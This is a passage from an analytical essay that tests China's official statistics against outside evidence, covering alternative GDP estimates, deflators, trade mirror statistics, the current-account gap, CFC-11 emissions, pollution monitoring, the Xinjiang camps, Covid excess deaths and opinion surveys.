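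They then measured each index's error against the partner-reported imports, both in the years used to fit the relationship and in 2016 to 2018. An index with no useful information would have an error of about 1. GDP alone had an average error of 0.85, electricity 0.68, Li's three indicators 0.61, and all 14 series together 0.56. The best combination had an error of 0.50. It included consumer expectations, electricity, exports, fixed-asset investment, floor space under construction, industrial production, rail freight and retail sales, but not GDP.

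Anyone who tries 16,383 combinations will find some that fit well by luck. The researchers also used the results for 2016 to 2018 to help choose the best combination, so those years could not independently test it. But the index of all 14 series required no such choice and gave similar results, so luck probably explains little of their main finding. From about 2013, official growth hardly varied around a slowly falling trend, while imports and the index varied about as much as they had before the 2008 financial crisis. This is strong evidence that the official figures were too smooth.

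The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco now publishes the eight-part index in *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*. The June 2026 update puts growth in the year to the last quarter of 2025 at 0.486 standard deviations below trend, which is mildly weak. Researchers used foreign records to help choose the index's inputs, but those inputs are Chinese statistics. If officials began to falsify several of them together, the index would be wrong too.

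### Why some indices cannot detect a constant exaggeration

The San Francisco index measures growth relative to its own trend, so it cannot detect some errors, such as an overstatement that is the same size every year. Suppose that true growth in three successive years is 5, 4 and 3 percent, and the NBS reports 7, 6 and 5. Subtracting the average from each series (4 from the true rates and 6 from the reported ones) leaves +1, 0 and −1 in both cases, so the two-point overstatement disappears.

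The index subtracts a moving trend rather than a fixed average, but this also removes any constant exaggeration. If reported growth is always higher than true growth by c, its trend is also too high by c, so subtracting the trend removes c. A moving trend can also remove an exaggeration that grows slowly, so only a fairly sudden change in the size of the exaggeration would be visible.

Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel (2020), in *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT*, acknowledge that the index is suited to measuring cycles, "not systematic bias". They still conclude that it gives no sign of a sizeable systematic bias in the official data. That is true, but the index would probably give no sign of such a bias even if it existed.

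The same problem affects a prominent defense of the recent figures by four economists at the Federal Reserve Board. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combines data on industrial production, retail sales, property, exports to China reported by its trading partners, and other activity into an alternative growth rate. It uses these data to estimate the economy's ups and downs but takes the long-run trend from official GDP.

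Their measure fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate barely moved. From early 2020 until the data end in late 2024, the two stayed close, and both ended at around 5 percent. The economists concluded that the recent official figures did not appear to be overstated. But if the NBS had added two percentage points to growth every year, their measure would have included them too.

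Their result still has some value. China's property market collapsed after 2021, and they report that since August 2020 residential construction has fallen by more than 40 percent and property sales by more than 70 percent. If officials had suddenly begun hiding much of the damage, the alternative measure should have fallen below the official one, unless the trend absorbed the difference. The economists also argue that growth could have continued because foreign demand and government support kept factory output strong, and investment in manufacturing rose by more than 2 percent of GDP between 2020 and 2024.

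They also argue that the official figures have become less smooth, but this argument is weak. They measured volatility over five-year periods, so every period that ended between early 2020 and late 2024 included the first Covid lockdown. The collapse in growth during that lockdown could make the whole period look volatile even if the NBS smoothed the figures for every later quarter.

### The lockdown of early 2020

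The first lockdown was an unusual test of substitute measures because only the size of the fall in output was in doubt. In mid-March 2020, Capital Economics estimated that first-quarter GDP would be 16 percent lower than a year earlier. The firm used proxies such as daily coal use at power plants, subway ridership, traffic congestion and the brightness of industrial parks, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Cancels Coal Reports Amid Economic Doubts*. About a month later, the NBS reported a fall of 6.8 percent, the first contraction in four decades.

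An index made from traffic and coal would exaggerate the fall in GDP during a lockdown in any country. Lockdowns reduce subway ridership much more than GDP, since people who work from home still produce something and farms, hospitals and banks keep operating. The gap of 9 percentage points therefore does not show that the NBS hid more than half of the slump. Economists surveyed by Bloomberg had expected a fall of 6 percent, close to the official figure, but this is weak support for that figure because some of them may have been predicting what the NBS would announce.

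Beauregard and colleagues thought the official data had captured the slump. Official growth fell 6.4 standard deviations below its trend, while the San Francisco index fell only 4.0. But a standard deviation measures how much a series usually varies, and official growth had varied very little for years. A fall of the same number of percentage points is therefore more standard deviations in the official series. Years of smoothing could have made the official slump look large on this scale even if the true slump was larger.

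Radio Free Asia also reports that five of China's six biggest state-owned power companies had stopped disclosing their daily coal use by early July. Soon afterward, the NBS announced that the economy had returned to growth in the second quarter, expanding 3.2 percent. The companies gave no reason, and the timing looks suspicious, but coal prices were rising and the companies may have wanted to hide their needs from suppliers. National electricity use rose 6.1 percent in June, so at least part of the recovery appears to have been real.

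### How BOFIT got 3.5 and 5.7 percent for the same quarter

Much of the present dispute is about the deflator. Suppose nominal GDP grows 4 percent. If prices fell 1 percent, real growth is 1.04 ÷ 0.99 − 1, or about 5 percent. If prices rose 0.5 percent, it is 1.04 ÷ 1.005 − 1, or about 3.5 percent. Few shoppers would notice a 1.5-point difference in annual inflation, but it can determine whether China meets its growth target.

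The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) publishes an alternative growth rate. It accepts the official GDP figures in yuan and the official price indices, but combines the indices in its own ways. BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025) describes two methods. The first uses the price indices that Chinese officials say they apply to services, industry, construction and agriculture. The second uses principal components to summarize a large set of price indices from across the economy. Together the methods produce seven deflators, each of which gives an estimate of real growth, and BOFIT averages the seven estimates.

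In the third quarter of 2025, nominal GDP grew 3.7 percent and the official real growth rate was 4.8 percent, so the official deflator fell about 1 percent. BOFIT's first method gave average real growth of 3.5 percent, which implies that prices rose about 0.2 percent. The second gave an average of 5.7 percent, which implies that they fell about 1.9 percent. The average of all seven estimates was a tenth of a point below the official rate, but this does not confirm that rate, because one group of estimates was well below it and the other was well above it.

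BOFIT's estimates of China's growth have been both above and below the official rates. According to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Chinese GDP in Wonderland*, they were slightly higher in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They fell below the official rates after 2013, and just before the pandemic they were under 4 percent when official growth was close to 6 percent. For 2020 as a whole, BOFIT estimated zero growth.

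More recent estimates are also low. BOFIT's *China's economic growth settled in third quarter* (2024) put growth below 4 percent in both the second and third quarters of 2024, against official rates of 4.7 and 4.6. BOFIT's *In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target* (2026) put growth about one percentage point below the official 5.0 for 2025 as a whole, and at 3.3 percent in the last quarter. For the second quarter of 2026, BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) gives 3.1 percent, within a range of 1.2 to 4.7. That estimate suggests that growth was lower than the official 4.3 percent, but the official figure is within the range and could be right.

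Prices have become no easier to interpret since they began rising again. In June 2026 the value of China's microchip exports was up 120 percent from a year earlier, but the volume was up only 5.1 percent. Anyone who underestimated the rise in chip prices would greatly overestimate real export growth.

Figures carried by 中国网 show that the prices factories received rose 2.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while the prices they paid for inputs rose 3.6 percent. Single deflation ignores input prices, so it may now understate growth, the reverse of what Lai and Zhu found for 2015.

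### Investment that rose and fell at once

Rhodium Group disputes much more than the deflator. In *China's Economy*, Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025) estimated each type of spending separately and concluded that the economy grew 2.5 to 3.0 percent in 2025. The table compares their full-year estimates with the NBS figures available at the time.

| Contribution to growth in 2025, in percentage points | NBS, first three quarters | Rhodium, full year |
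|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

Investment accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. China's monthly figure for fixed-asset investment, which covers spending on things like buildings, roads and machines, fell about 8 percent in money terms in the third quarter of 2025. But in the GDP accounts for the same quarter, investment reportedly added 0.9 percentage points to growth. Rosen and his co-authors wrote that this "makes no sense" and that the NBS had offered no compelling explanation.

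The two measures may differ for several reasons. They treat land sales and second-hand equipment differently, so a fall in land sales could reduce fixed-asset investment without reducing GDP. Only the GDP measure includes changes in inventories, the goods that firms have produced or bought but not yet sold or used. BOFIT notes that Chinese firms often build up inventories when demand is weak. GDP correctly includes these goods, but a buildup of unsold products such as cars is a poor sign for production the following year.

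Falling costs matter too, because the monthly investment figure is in yuan and isn't adjusted for prices. Yicai Global's *Is the Chinese Economy Running Out of Gas?* estimates that fixed-asset investment rose 1.8 percent in real terms in the first three quarters of 2025, although the headline figure fell about 0.5 percent. Falling costs could therefore explain much of the discrepancy up to September. But unless they fell at an extraordinary rate, they cannot explain the last quarter, when fixed-asset investment fell about 15 percent by BOFIT's calculation and the GDP accounts still showed investment adding 0.7 percentage points to growth.

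The monthly investment figure may be wrong. Provincial officials inflated investment for years, and if they reported more honestly in 2025, a comparison with the previous year's inflated figure would show a fall even if investment had not fallen. Rosen and his co-authors say that fixed-asset investment has been overstated before and that it declined fast enough in late 2025 to cast doubt on the data. These doubts make it weaker evidence against the GDP figure.

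Other indicators support their case even without that series. New building starts were more than 75 percent below their peak in early 2021, bank lending was growing at a record low rate, and factories were using less of their capacity. Investment was probably weaker than the GDP accounts suggest, but these indicators cannot show whether this weakness reduced growth by a full percentage point.

The contradiction continued in 2026. BOFIT reports that investment added 1.5 percentage points to official growth in the second quarter, although fixed-asset investment fell about 5.3 percent in the first half of the year. Spending on construction and installation fell 8 percent, while equipment spending rose 8 percent. By the end of September, fixed-asset investment was down 7.2 percent for the year. Industrial prices were rising by then, so falling costs are a less convincing explanation than in 2025,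 although construction may still have become cheaper.

### Does persistent deflation rule out 5 percent growth?

Rosen and his co-authors also pointed to deflation, which China had reported for ten consecutive quarters by late 2025. They wrote that no economy had ever recorded 5 percent real growth during years of persistent deflation, and they doubted that China was the first to do so.

This is a reasonable base rate, but it cannot settle the question. Deflation usually accompanies slow growth because weak demand causes both. But prices can also fall because production grows faster than demand, and there is evidence that this was happening in parts of the Chinese economy. Yicai Global reports that the number of passenger cars sold in the third quarter of 2025 rose 14 percent while their total value did not change. Rhodium's own figures show export volumes growing 10 percent as export prices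 fell.

China's economy may have grown quickly in the late 1990s while prices fell, if the spending diaries that Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu studied are a good guide.

Deflation also creates a difficulty for Rhodium. When prices fall, real growth is faster than nominal growth. Official nominal GDP grew 3.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If real growth was 3 percent, prices must have risen about 0.7 percent, which is inconsistent with the deflation that Rhodium emphasizes. Rhodium's estimate can therefore be right only if the official nominal growth figure is also too high. That is possible, particularly if investment is overstated, but it is a more serious accusation than BOFIT's.

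The argument applies less to 2026 in any case, because the official deflator was rising again.

### The estimates side by side

Capital Economics' *China Activity Monitor* (2026) put growth at around 3 percent in May 2026, close to BOFIT's estimate for the second quarter. The main estimates since 2024 are below, in percent.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBS | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 (first three quarters) |
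| Barcelona and colleagues | About 5 (recent quarters) | – | – |
| BOFIT | Below 4 (second and third quarters) | About 4 | 3.2 (first quarter), 3.1 (second) |
| Rosen and colleagues | 2.4 to 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 2.5 (full-year forecast from December 2025) |
| Capital Economics | – | – | Around 3 (May) |

In February 2026 the economist Menzie Chinn compared the BOFIT, Rhodium and San Francisco measures in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*. He concluded that China had overstated growth since the property slump began in 2021. Most of the alternative measures support that conclusion, but they are not independent of one another, because all of them use Chinese statistics and some use the same series. Cumulatively, Rhodium's growth estimates imply that the economy in 2025 was about 11 percent smaller than the official figures showed, with all of the difference arising since 2022.

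BOFIT's estimate of about 4 percent growth for 2025 seems a better starting point than Rhodium's because it requires fewer official numbers to be wrong. But BOFIT would miss any exaggeration in the yuan total, so true growth could be lower. The Federal Reserve economists' result is a reason to doubt that officials suddenly began hiding a much deeper slump, but it is not evidence against a long-standing exaggeration.

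BOFIT's economists seem to weigh other evidence alongside their own index when they forecast China's growth, perhaps including the official figures. In a forecast published on November 2, BOFIT (2026) expects growth of around 4 percent in 2026, although its index showed growth of only 3.2 and 3.1 percent in the first two quarters. For the year to average 4 percent, growth in the second half would have to be nearly 5 percent, yet BOFIT reports that the economy has slowed during the year.

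BOFIT also expects the NBS to report growth within the target range of 4.5 to 5 percent, which is higher than BOFIT's own forecast for the Chinese economy. It lists poor statistics and government censorship among the reasons that the true state of the economy is hard to assess.

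## Foreign records, satellites and air samples: what can be checked without Chinese officials

Nearly all the alternative growth rates depend at least partly on Chinese statistics, but for many narrower questions, foreigners have evidence that did not come from Chinese officials. Customs officers in other countries count the goods that arrive from China, and instruments on a Korean island measure the air that blows in from Shandong. These checks have confirmed some official claims and refuted others. They work best on things that leave a physical trace, and much less well for finding out how many people were affected or why.

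### Fake exports to Hong Kong

When a Chinese factory sells shoes to Japan, Chinese customs records an export and Japanese customs records an import. The Japanese figure is a mirror statistic, meaning the other party's record of the same transaction, and it should be close to the Chinese figure.

China's trade figures seldom match its partners' figures exactly. Day (2015) explains why in *Assessing China's Merchandise Trade Data Using Mirror Statistics*, written for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, which Day puts at 5 percent of the value, while export figures leave them out. Goods shipped in March may arrive in April, so the two countries may record them in different months. Goods may also pass through Hong Kong, so that China records an export to Hong Kong while Australia records an import from China.

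In 2009, China recorded $1.03 of exports to Hong Kong for every $1 of imports from China that Hong Kong recorded. By March 2013 the figure had reached $2.35, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by ForexLive (2014). Freight costs don't explain the gap, because they would have made Hong Kong's figure higher than China's. Hong Kong's statistics office told Bloomberg that it leaves out goods in transit, as IBTimes UK reported, but it also left them out in 2009, so this doesn't explain the increase.

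The main cause was probably fake invoices. China limited the flow of speculative money into the country, but let exporters convert their dollar earnings into yuan freely. The yuan paid more interest than the dollar, and investors expected it to rise. A company could invent or inflate an export, bring in dollars as the "payment" and invest them in yuan. According to AJOT's *Surging China-Hong Kong Trade Raises Doubts Over Recovery*, the government acknowledged in 2013 that such transactions had inflated some of the data. The government tightened its checks on trade documents, but in June 2014 the ratio was still $1.31.

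In this case the companies were deceiving their own government, so the official figure could be inflated even if officials reported it honestly. The incentive later reversed. From early 2014, investors increasingly expected the yuan to fall, so companies had a reason to overstate imports to move money out.

Mirror statistics also showed that most of China's trade data were sound. Day compared them with the records of more than 40 trading partners, which accounted for over 70 percent of China's trade. Growth matched closely for most of the decade to 2015, and the trends in exports to Japan, Australia and the European Union also matched well. From 2012 the Chinese export figures were too high and too volatile, mostly because of Hong Kong. The comparison is good evidence for the trade data but provides little evidence about GDP, which the NBS compiles mainly from production.

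Sometimes the error is in the trading partner's records. Day suspects that importers in Indonesia and the Philippines understate their purchases to avoid duties. In 2025, China reported $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded arriving, according to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026). As much as a quarter of the goods may have escaped the tariffs, some through fraud. The American figures alone made the two economies appear to be separating faster than they were.

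### Loans that neither side reported

Mirror statistics don't help when neither side reports a transaction. China's state banks disclose little about their loans to developing countries, and many borrowers leave those loans out of the debt figures they report internationally.

Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch (2021), in *China's overseas lending*, compiled a loan-by-loan list of 4,900 Chinese loans and grants to 146 countries between 1949 and 2017. They used it to estimate what more than 100 countries still owed China, and found that the most widely used official debt statistics left out 50 percent of China's official lending to developing countries. By 2017 China had become the world's largest official creditor, ahead of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

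A loan can be missing from a database without being secret, although journalists often call these loans "hidden debt". Chinese banks often lend to a foreign state-owned company rather than to the country's finance ministry, and the ministry may not keep track of what the company owes. The borrowers are therefore responsible for some of the gap. The estimate could also be too low, because researchers miss some loans, or too high, because banks do not always pay out the full amount they have promised.

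Stanford SCCEI's *China's Overseas Lending* also uses the list to count more than 150 defaults, restructurings and similar events involving Chinese loans since 2000.

### Is China's external surplus larger than reported?

A country's current account combines its trade in goods and services with its income from abroad, mostly from investments. China reported a surplus of $253 billion for 2023. Brad Setser, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the true figure was closer to $700 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China Should Explain Enormous Data Gaps, US Ex-Official Says* (2024). A larger surplus would strengthen the case that China keeps its currency too cheap.

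Part of Setser's argument concerns China's goods surplus. Chinese customs publishes one figure for it, and the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), which compiles the current account, publishes another. The two used to be close. The table gives both in billions of dollars, taken from *China's Observation of Factoryless Goods Production and the Data Bridging Practices*, a presentation by a SAFE official (Yang, 2025).

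| | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs surplus | 421 | 637 | 838 | 822 | 992 |
| SAFE surplus | 393 | 563 | 665 | 594 | 768 |
| Difference | 28 | 74 | 173 | 228 | 224 |

In 2022, SAFE stopped deriving its figure from customs data. More than 13,000 large companies, which account for about 70 percent of the trade, now report to it from their financial records, and it uses bank payments for the rest. The IMF explained in a 2024 report how this could lower the surplus. Suppose a foreign company that owns no factories pays a Chinese contractor $60 for a phone and sells it for $100. If the customer is abroad, customs usually records an export of $100, but SAFE records only the $60 that the contractor received. If the customer is in China, the phone never crosses the border and customs records nothing. SAFE records an export of $60 and an import of $100, because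 the foreign company bought the phone from China and then sold it back. In both cases, SAFE's surplus is $40 lower than the customs surplus.

International rules do tell statisticians to record trade when ownership changes, so the principle is sound, but the amount is disputed. In *China’s Current Account Surplus Is Likely Much Bigger Than Reported*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser points out that foreign companies' operations in China did not obviously change in 2020 or 2021, when the gap began to open. He also argues that moving a foreign company's profits into the goods account should take them out of another account and leave the total unchanged. Outsiders can compare customs data with trading partners' records, but Setser notes in a later article for the Council that nobody can do this with SAFE's new source. SAFE may not know how much of the gap comes from such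 phones. Yang says companies left out countries and products when they reported their trade, so the data cannot measure these arrangements accurately.

Both sides agree that the new method reduced "errors and omissions", the residual that makes the accounts balance. SAFE's statisticians see this as a sign of better data. Setser sees a possible motive for the change, because money that leaves China secretly ends up in this residual, and a smaller surplus makes that outflow look smaller.

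Chang Ma and Shang-Jin Wei offer a different defense of SAFE in *The Chinese Current Account Imbalances* (2026). They argue that customs overstates the surplus because exporters exaggerate sales to claim tax rebates and importers understate purchases to avoid tariffs. Adjusting for this brings the customs and SAFE figures much closer. They also adjust for the freight included in import figures, which makes the customs surplus larger, so fraud must account for even more of the gap.

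Setser and Brian Peters, formerly of the New York Fed, tested the fraud explanation in *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*. If Chinese exporters were inventing sales, those sales should not appear in their trading partners' customs records. They added up the discrepancies between China's records and those of nine partners. The total fell from about $74 billion in 2018 to between $10 billion and $17 billion from 2020 onward. This drop came before most of the gap between the customs and SAFE figures opened. They conclude that the cause of the gap lies in SAFE's calculations.

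The timing supports China's export figures, but the test is weaker than it looks. Partners' figures should be higher than China's because they include freight. If freight adds 5 percent, the gap on the $640 billion of exports in the test should be $32 billion. The actual gap was $10 billion, so Chinese exporters could have exaggerated somewhat. The nine partners also bought less than a fifth of China's exports in 2024, and a comparison of exports cannot detect cheating on imports.

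The rest of Setser's argument concerns investment income. He estimates that China's interest-paying foreign assets exceed its foreign-currency debts by just over $4 trillion. At 3 or 4 percent, that difference should earn $120 to $160 billion a year. Yet China reports an overall investment income deficit of $125 billion, which can be right only if foreign companies earn far more in China than Chinese companies earn abroad. Ma and Wei reply that some of China's foreign assets, including loans to developing countries, may pay little or even lose money. The defaults that Horn and his co-authors found make this plausible for some of the loans, but not for the US Treasury bonds in China's reserves.

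The IMF has taken a middle position. Its *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) calls the trade data "broadly adequate" but asks for a better explanation of the gap. Chinese officials replied that they would need data from multinationals' foreign headquarters. The reported surplus is probably too low, but to conclude that it is understated by several hundred billion dollars, one must reject most of SAFE's adjustment as well as its income figures. The lower number has not spared Beijing criticism. In July, the IMF (2026) used official data to put the 2025 surplus at 3.8 percent of GDP, and judged the yuan to be undervalued by 17 to 25 percent.

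### Tracing a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, banned its production worldwide from 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2013, which suggested that someone was making it again.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used frequent air samples from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Clean ocean air gave a steady background reading, and air from polluting regions raised the reading above it. The researchers used weather data to reconstruct the air's path, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground would best reproduce the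 readings. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

Measurements at the same stations later showed that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 level and no higher than before the increase. Emissions of two related gases fell a year or two earlier. One of them, carbon tetrachloride, is used to make CFC-11, so its decline suggests that factories had stopped production, not just that old foam was leaking more slowly.

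This was close to an ideal case for an outside check because CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts in the atmosphere for about half a century and drifts across borders, where a laboratory in Korea can measure it without China's permission. But the stations were not well placed to detect emissions from western and southern China, so the rest of the global increase could have come from there or from another country. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that the study could not determine which industry was responsible. Journalists and environmental investigators had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the authorities had already shut some illegal plants. The readings do not show whether officials knew about the factories.

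### Smokestacks and pollution monitors

China requires large power plants to monitor the gases in their smokestacks continuously. Stricter limits on sulfur dioxide took effect for existing coal plants in July 2014. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared what the plants then reported with satellite measurements. Reported concentrations fell about 14 percent. In regions with the looser new limits, the plants' reports and the satellite data were correlated. In "key regions", where the new limit was a quarter of the standard limit elsewhere, plants reported large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm.

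The most likely explanation is that some plants falsified their readings where the rule was hardest to meet, as the theory of targets predicts. The satellite evidence is less direct than a reading from a sensor in the chimney, because a satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide in a column of air, including gas from nearby steel mills and home stoves, which are common in key regions. A plant could also cut the concentration in its smoke but burn more coal, so its total emissions might not fall.

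Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022) studied air-quality monitors in Chinese cities. Local staff could alter the readings until the central government automated the stations, which it did on different dates in different cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust and soot, jumped 35 percent as soon as a city's stations were automated, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so the air itself had not suddenly become worse. Differences between the old and new equipment might explain some of the change, but the simplest explanation for most of it is that cities had been underreporting pollution.

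The reform made China's pollution record look worse just as the air was getting cleaner. Satellite data show a large fall in fine-particle pollution after 2013, but comparing a city's old, falsified readings with its new, genuine ones understates the improvement. Some officials still cheated after monitoring was automated. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the monitors to filter the air, and a court later sent them to prison.

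### The Xinjiang camps

Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2017, after several years of deadly attacks that the government blamed on separatists and religious extremists, the authorities began detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other minorities.

The first evidence of the detentions came from Uyghurs abroad who had lost contact with relatives, and from a few former detainees who reached Kazakhstan and described crowded cells, political lessons and beatings. Beijing dismissed the witnesses as liars. Their accounts were consistent but few, and each witness knew only the places where he or she had been held.

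Researchers then turned to documents that were not written for foreigners. In 2018 the German researcher Adrian Zenz collected 73 notices in which local governments in Xinjiang invited companies to build or equip re-education facilities, at a total cost of about 680 million yuan. Some listed watchtowers, barbed wire and surveillance systems among the requirements. Officials have little reason to invent such details in notices meant for builders. However, a notice shows only that officials planned a facility, not whether it was finished or who was held there.

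Satellite images confirmed that the buildings existed. Shawn Zhang, a Chinese law student in Canada, used addresses from the notices to find walled compounds in commercial satellite images, and showed that many had appeared or expanded since 2017. Journalists at BuzzFeed News later noticed that the Chinese mapping service Baidu displayed blank squares over known camps. They searched other blank squares and by 2020 had identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. Such lists contain some mistakes and uncertain cases, because schools can also be walled. Chinese officials said that several sites on one list were schools or offices.

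The official account changed as this evidence accumulated. In August 2018 a Chinese official, Hu Lianhe, told a United Nations committee in Geneva that there was "no such thing as re-education centers" in Xinjiang. Two months later, Xinjiang revised its law to authorize "vocational skills education and training centers". The region's chairman, Shohrat Zakir, then told Xinhua that people learned Mandarin, law and job skills there. From then on, both sides accepted that the centers existed but disagreed about whether people were free to leave.

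Leaked documents contradicted the claim that this was ordinary schooling. In a 2017 instruction, which an international group of journalists published in 2019, Xinjiang's security chief told staff to prevent escapes and double-lock the doors. In 2022, Zenz and a group of news organizations published files that a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files included more than 2,800 photographs of detainees and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. Leaks can be forged, but the journalists found evidence that the files were authentic when they compared them with satellite images, telephoned officers named in them and contacted detainees' relatives abroad.

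The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on August 31, 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's term ended. The office drew on Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, leaked documents and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in detention facilities there. It found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention between 2017 and 2019 and credible allegations of torture, and concluded that these may amount to crimes against humanity. China replied, in a document more than 100 pages long, that the assessment relied on lies by anti-China forces.

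Evidence from satellite operators, former detainees and Chinese builders supports the conclusion that the authorities built a large network of guarded compounds and held people there without trial and against their will. These sources did not get their information from Zenz, who was involved in so much of this research that China's defenders often try to discredit the whole case by attacking him.

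The number of detainees is much less certain. The figure of one million spread widely in 2018, partly because of an estimate by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist group. The group interviewed eight people from eight villages, whose answers suggested that about 10 percent of villagers were in camps, and applied that rate to the wider population. Eight interviews are too few for an estimate covering a region larger than Iran. Zenz also estimated about a million, using a table leaked to a Uyghur exile television station, and later suggested 1.8 million.

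Better evidence has since made the early figure look reasonable. The police files showed that 22,762 residents of one county, more than 12 percent of its adults, were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. The same rate across Xinjiang's Uyghurs and similar minorities would mean more than 1.2 million people. But the county is in the heavily Uyghur south, where detention may have been more common, and the figure includes convicted prisoners. In 2021, BuzzFeed News measured the compounds and used China's own standards for prison space to calculate that they had room for just over a million people at once. The number actually held could have been twice that if the buildings were crowded, or half that if they were half empty. It is safe to conclude that hundreds of thousands of people were detained, and about a million is plausible, but nobody outside the government has a reliable count.

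Anyone who doubts a researcher's satellite evidence of a building can buy another picture of it, because the building stays where it is. The number of people detained inside is harder to check. The roof hides them from the satellite, and the authorities may release one detainee, send another to prison and bring in a third. A count therefore depends on the date and on whether it includes everyone who was ever held or only those held at one time.

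Motives are even harder to check. The US government declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide, which in law requires an intent to destroy a group, at least in part. The UN assessment did not use the word. Official statistics show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 births per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. Together with accounts of forced sterilization, this is strong evidence of coercion. But the birth rate would have fallen whether the government meant to shrink the Uyghur population or to enforce birth limits that it had long ignored in the countryside. Leaked speeches from 2014, in which Xi Jinping demands "absolutely no mercy" in the struggle against terrorism and separatism, come closer to evidence of intent, but they don't contain an order to build camps.

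### Deaths after zero-Covid

China abandoned most of its "zero-Covid" restrictions on December 7, 2022, and the virus infected much of the population within weeks. On January 14, health officials announced 59,938 Covid-related deaths in hospitals between December 8 and January 12. Of these patients, 5,503 died of respiratory failure caused by the virus, and the rest had other illnesses as well as Covid. The count excluded deaths at home and in nursing homes, but it was still far higher than the few dozen deaths the government had previously acknowledged for the same wave.

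Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in a normal year. They had no national death records for December 2022 and January 2023, so they began with obituaries. Peking University and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Heilongjiang Province, publish notices when current or retired employees die. The researchers used notices from 2016 onward to calculate how many deaths to expect in those two months, then measured how far the actual number exceeded this.

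To extend the result to other provinces, they used searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for terms such as "funeral parlor" and "cremation". These searches rose and fell with deaths in the places they could check. They assumed the same relationship held elsewhere, estimated the percentage increase in mortality in each province, and multiplied it by the province's expected deaths. For example, if 50,000 people would normally have died and the searches implied an 80 percent increase, the excess would be 40,000 deaths.

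The total was 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over. China normally has about 10 million deaths a year, or 1.7 million in two months, so the estimate implies that deaths about doubled. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 4.43 million, but the true uncertainty is wider because both sources of data could mislead. Retired staff of elite universities are not typical of China, and they may be older or have better doctors than other people. Some people may have searched for crematoriums because they had seen videos of the queues outside, not because a relative had died.

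Other evidence supports a toll far above 60,000. In July 2023, Zhejiang Province reported 171,000 cremations for the first quarter of the year, compared with 99,000 a year earlier. It soon removed the figure from its website. Zhejiang has about 4.7 percent of China's population, so the same increase nationwide would mean about 1.5 million additional deaths. This estimate is rough, since one rich province may not be typical and the figure excludes everyone cremated in December. Several teams of epidemiologists modeled the spread of the virus and estimated between 1 and 1.5 million deaths.

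The NBS's own population figures also show a rise, from 10.41 million deaths in 2022 to 11.10 million in 2023. Aging explains part of this increase of 690,000, but some of the Covid deaths in December 2022 would already have raised that year's figure. The NBS bases these totals on a sample survey, which can miss people who lived alone because nobody is left in the household to report the death. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of about a million deaths or more much better than an exact figure of 1.87 million.

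China's official count of Covid deaths could be accurate for what it covered and still omit most of the dead. Reuters reported in January 2023 that some hospitals had discouraged doctors from writing Covid on death certificates, which suggests deliberate concealment. But China had also stopped mass testing, and many old people died at home untested, so even an honest health ministry would have missed their deaths. Obituaries and cremation records don't show which deaths officials hid and which they missed.

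## Surveys: what Chinese citizens say and what they may hold back

Outsiders have to ask people in China what they think of their government, because satellite images and customs records don't show it. The answers are usually very favorable. The best-known surveys come from the Ash Center, a research institute at Harvard. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) describes eight waves of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. A Chinese polling firm asked how satisfied people were with each level of government, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table shows the percentage who chose 3 or 4.

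| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
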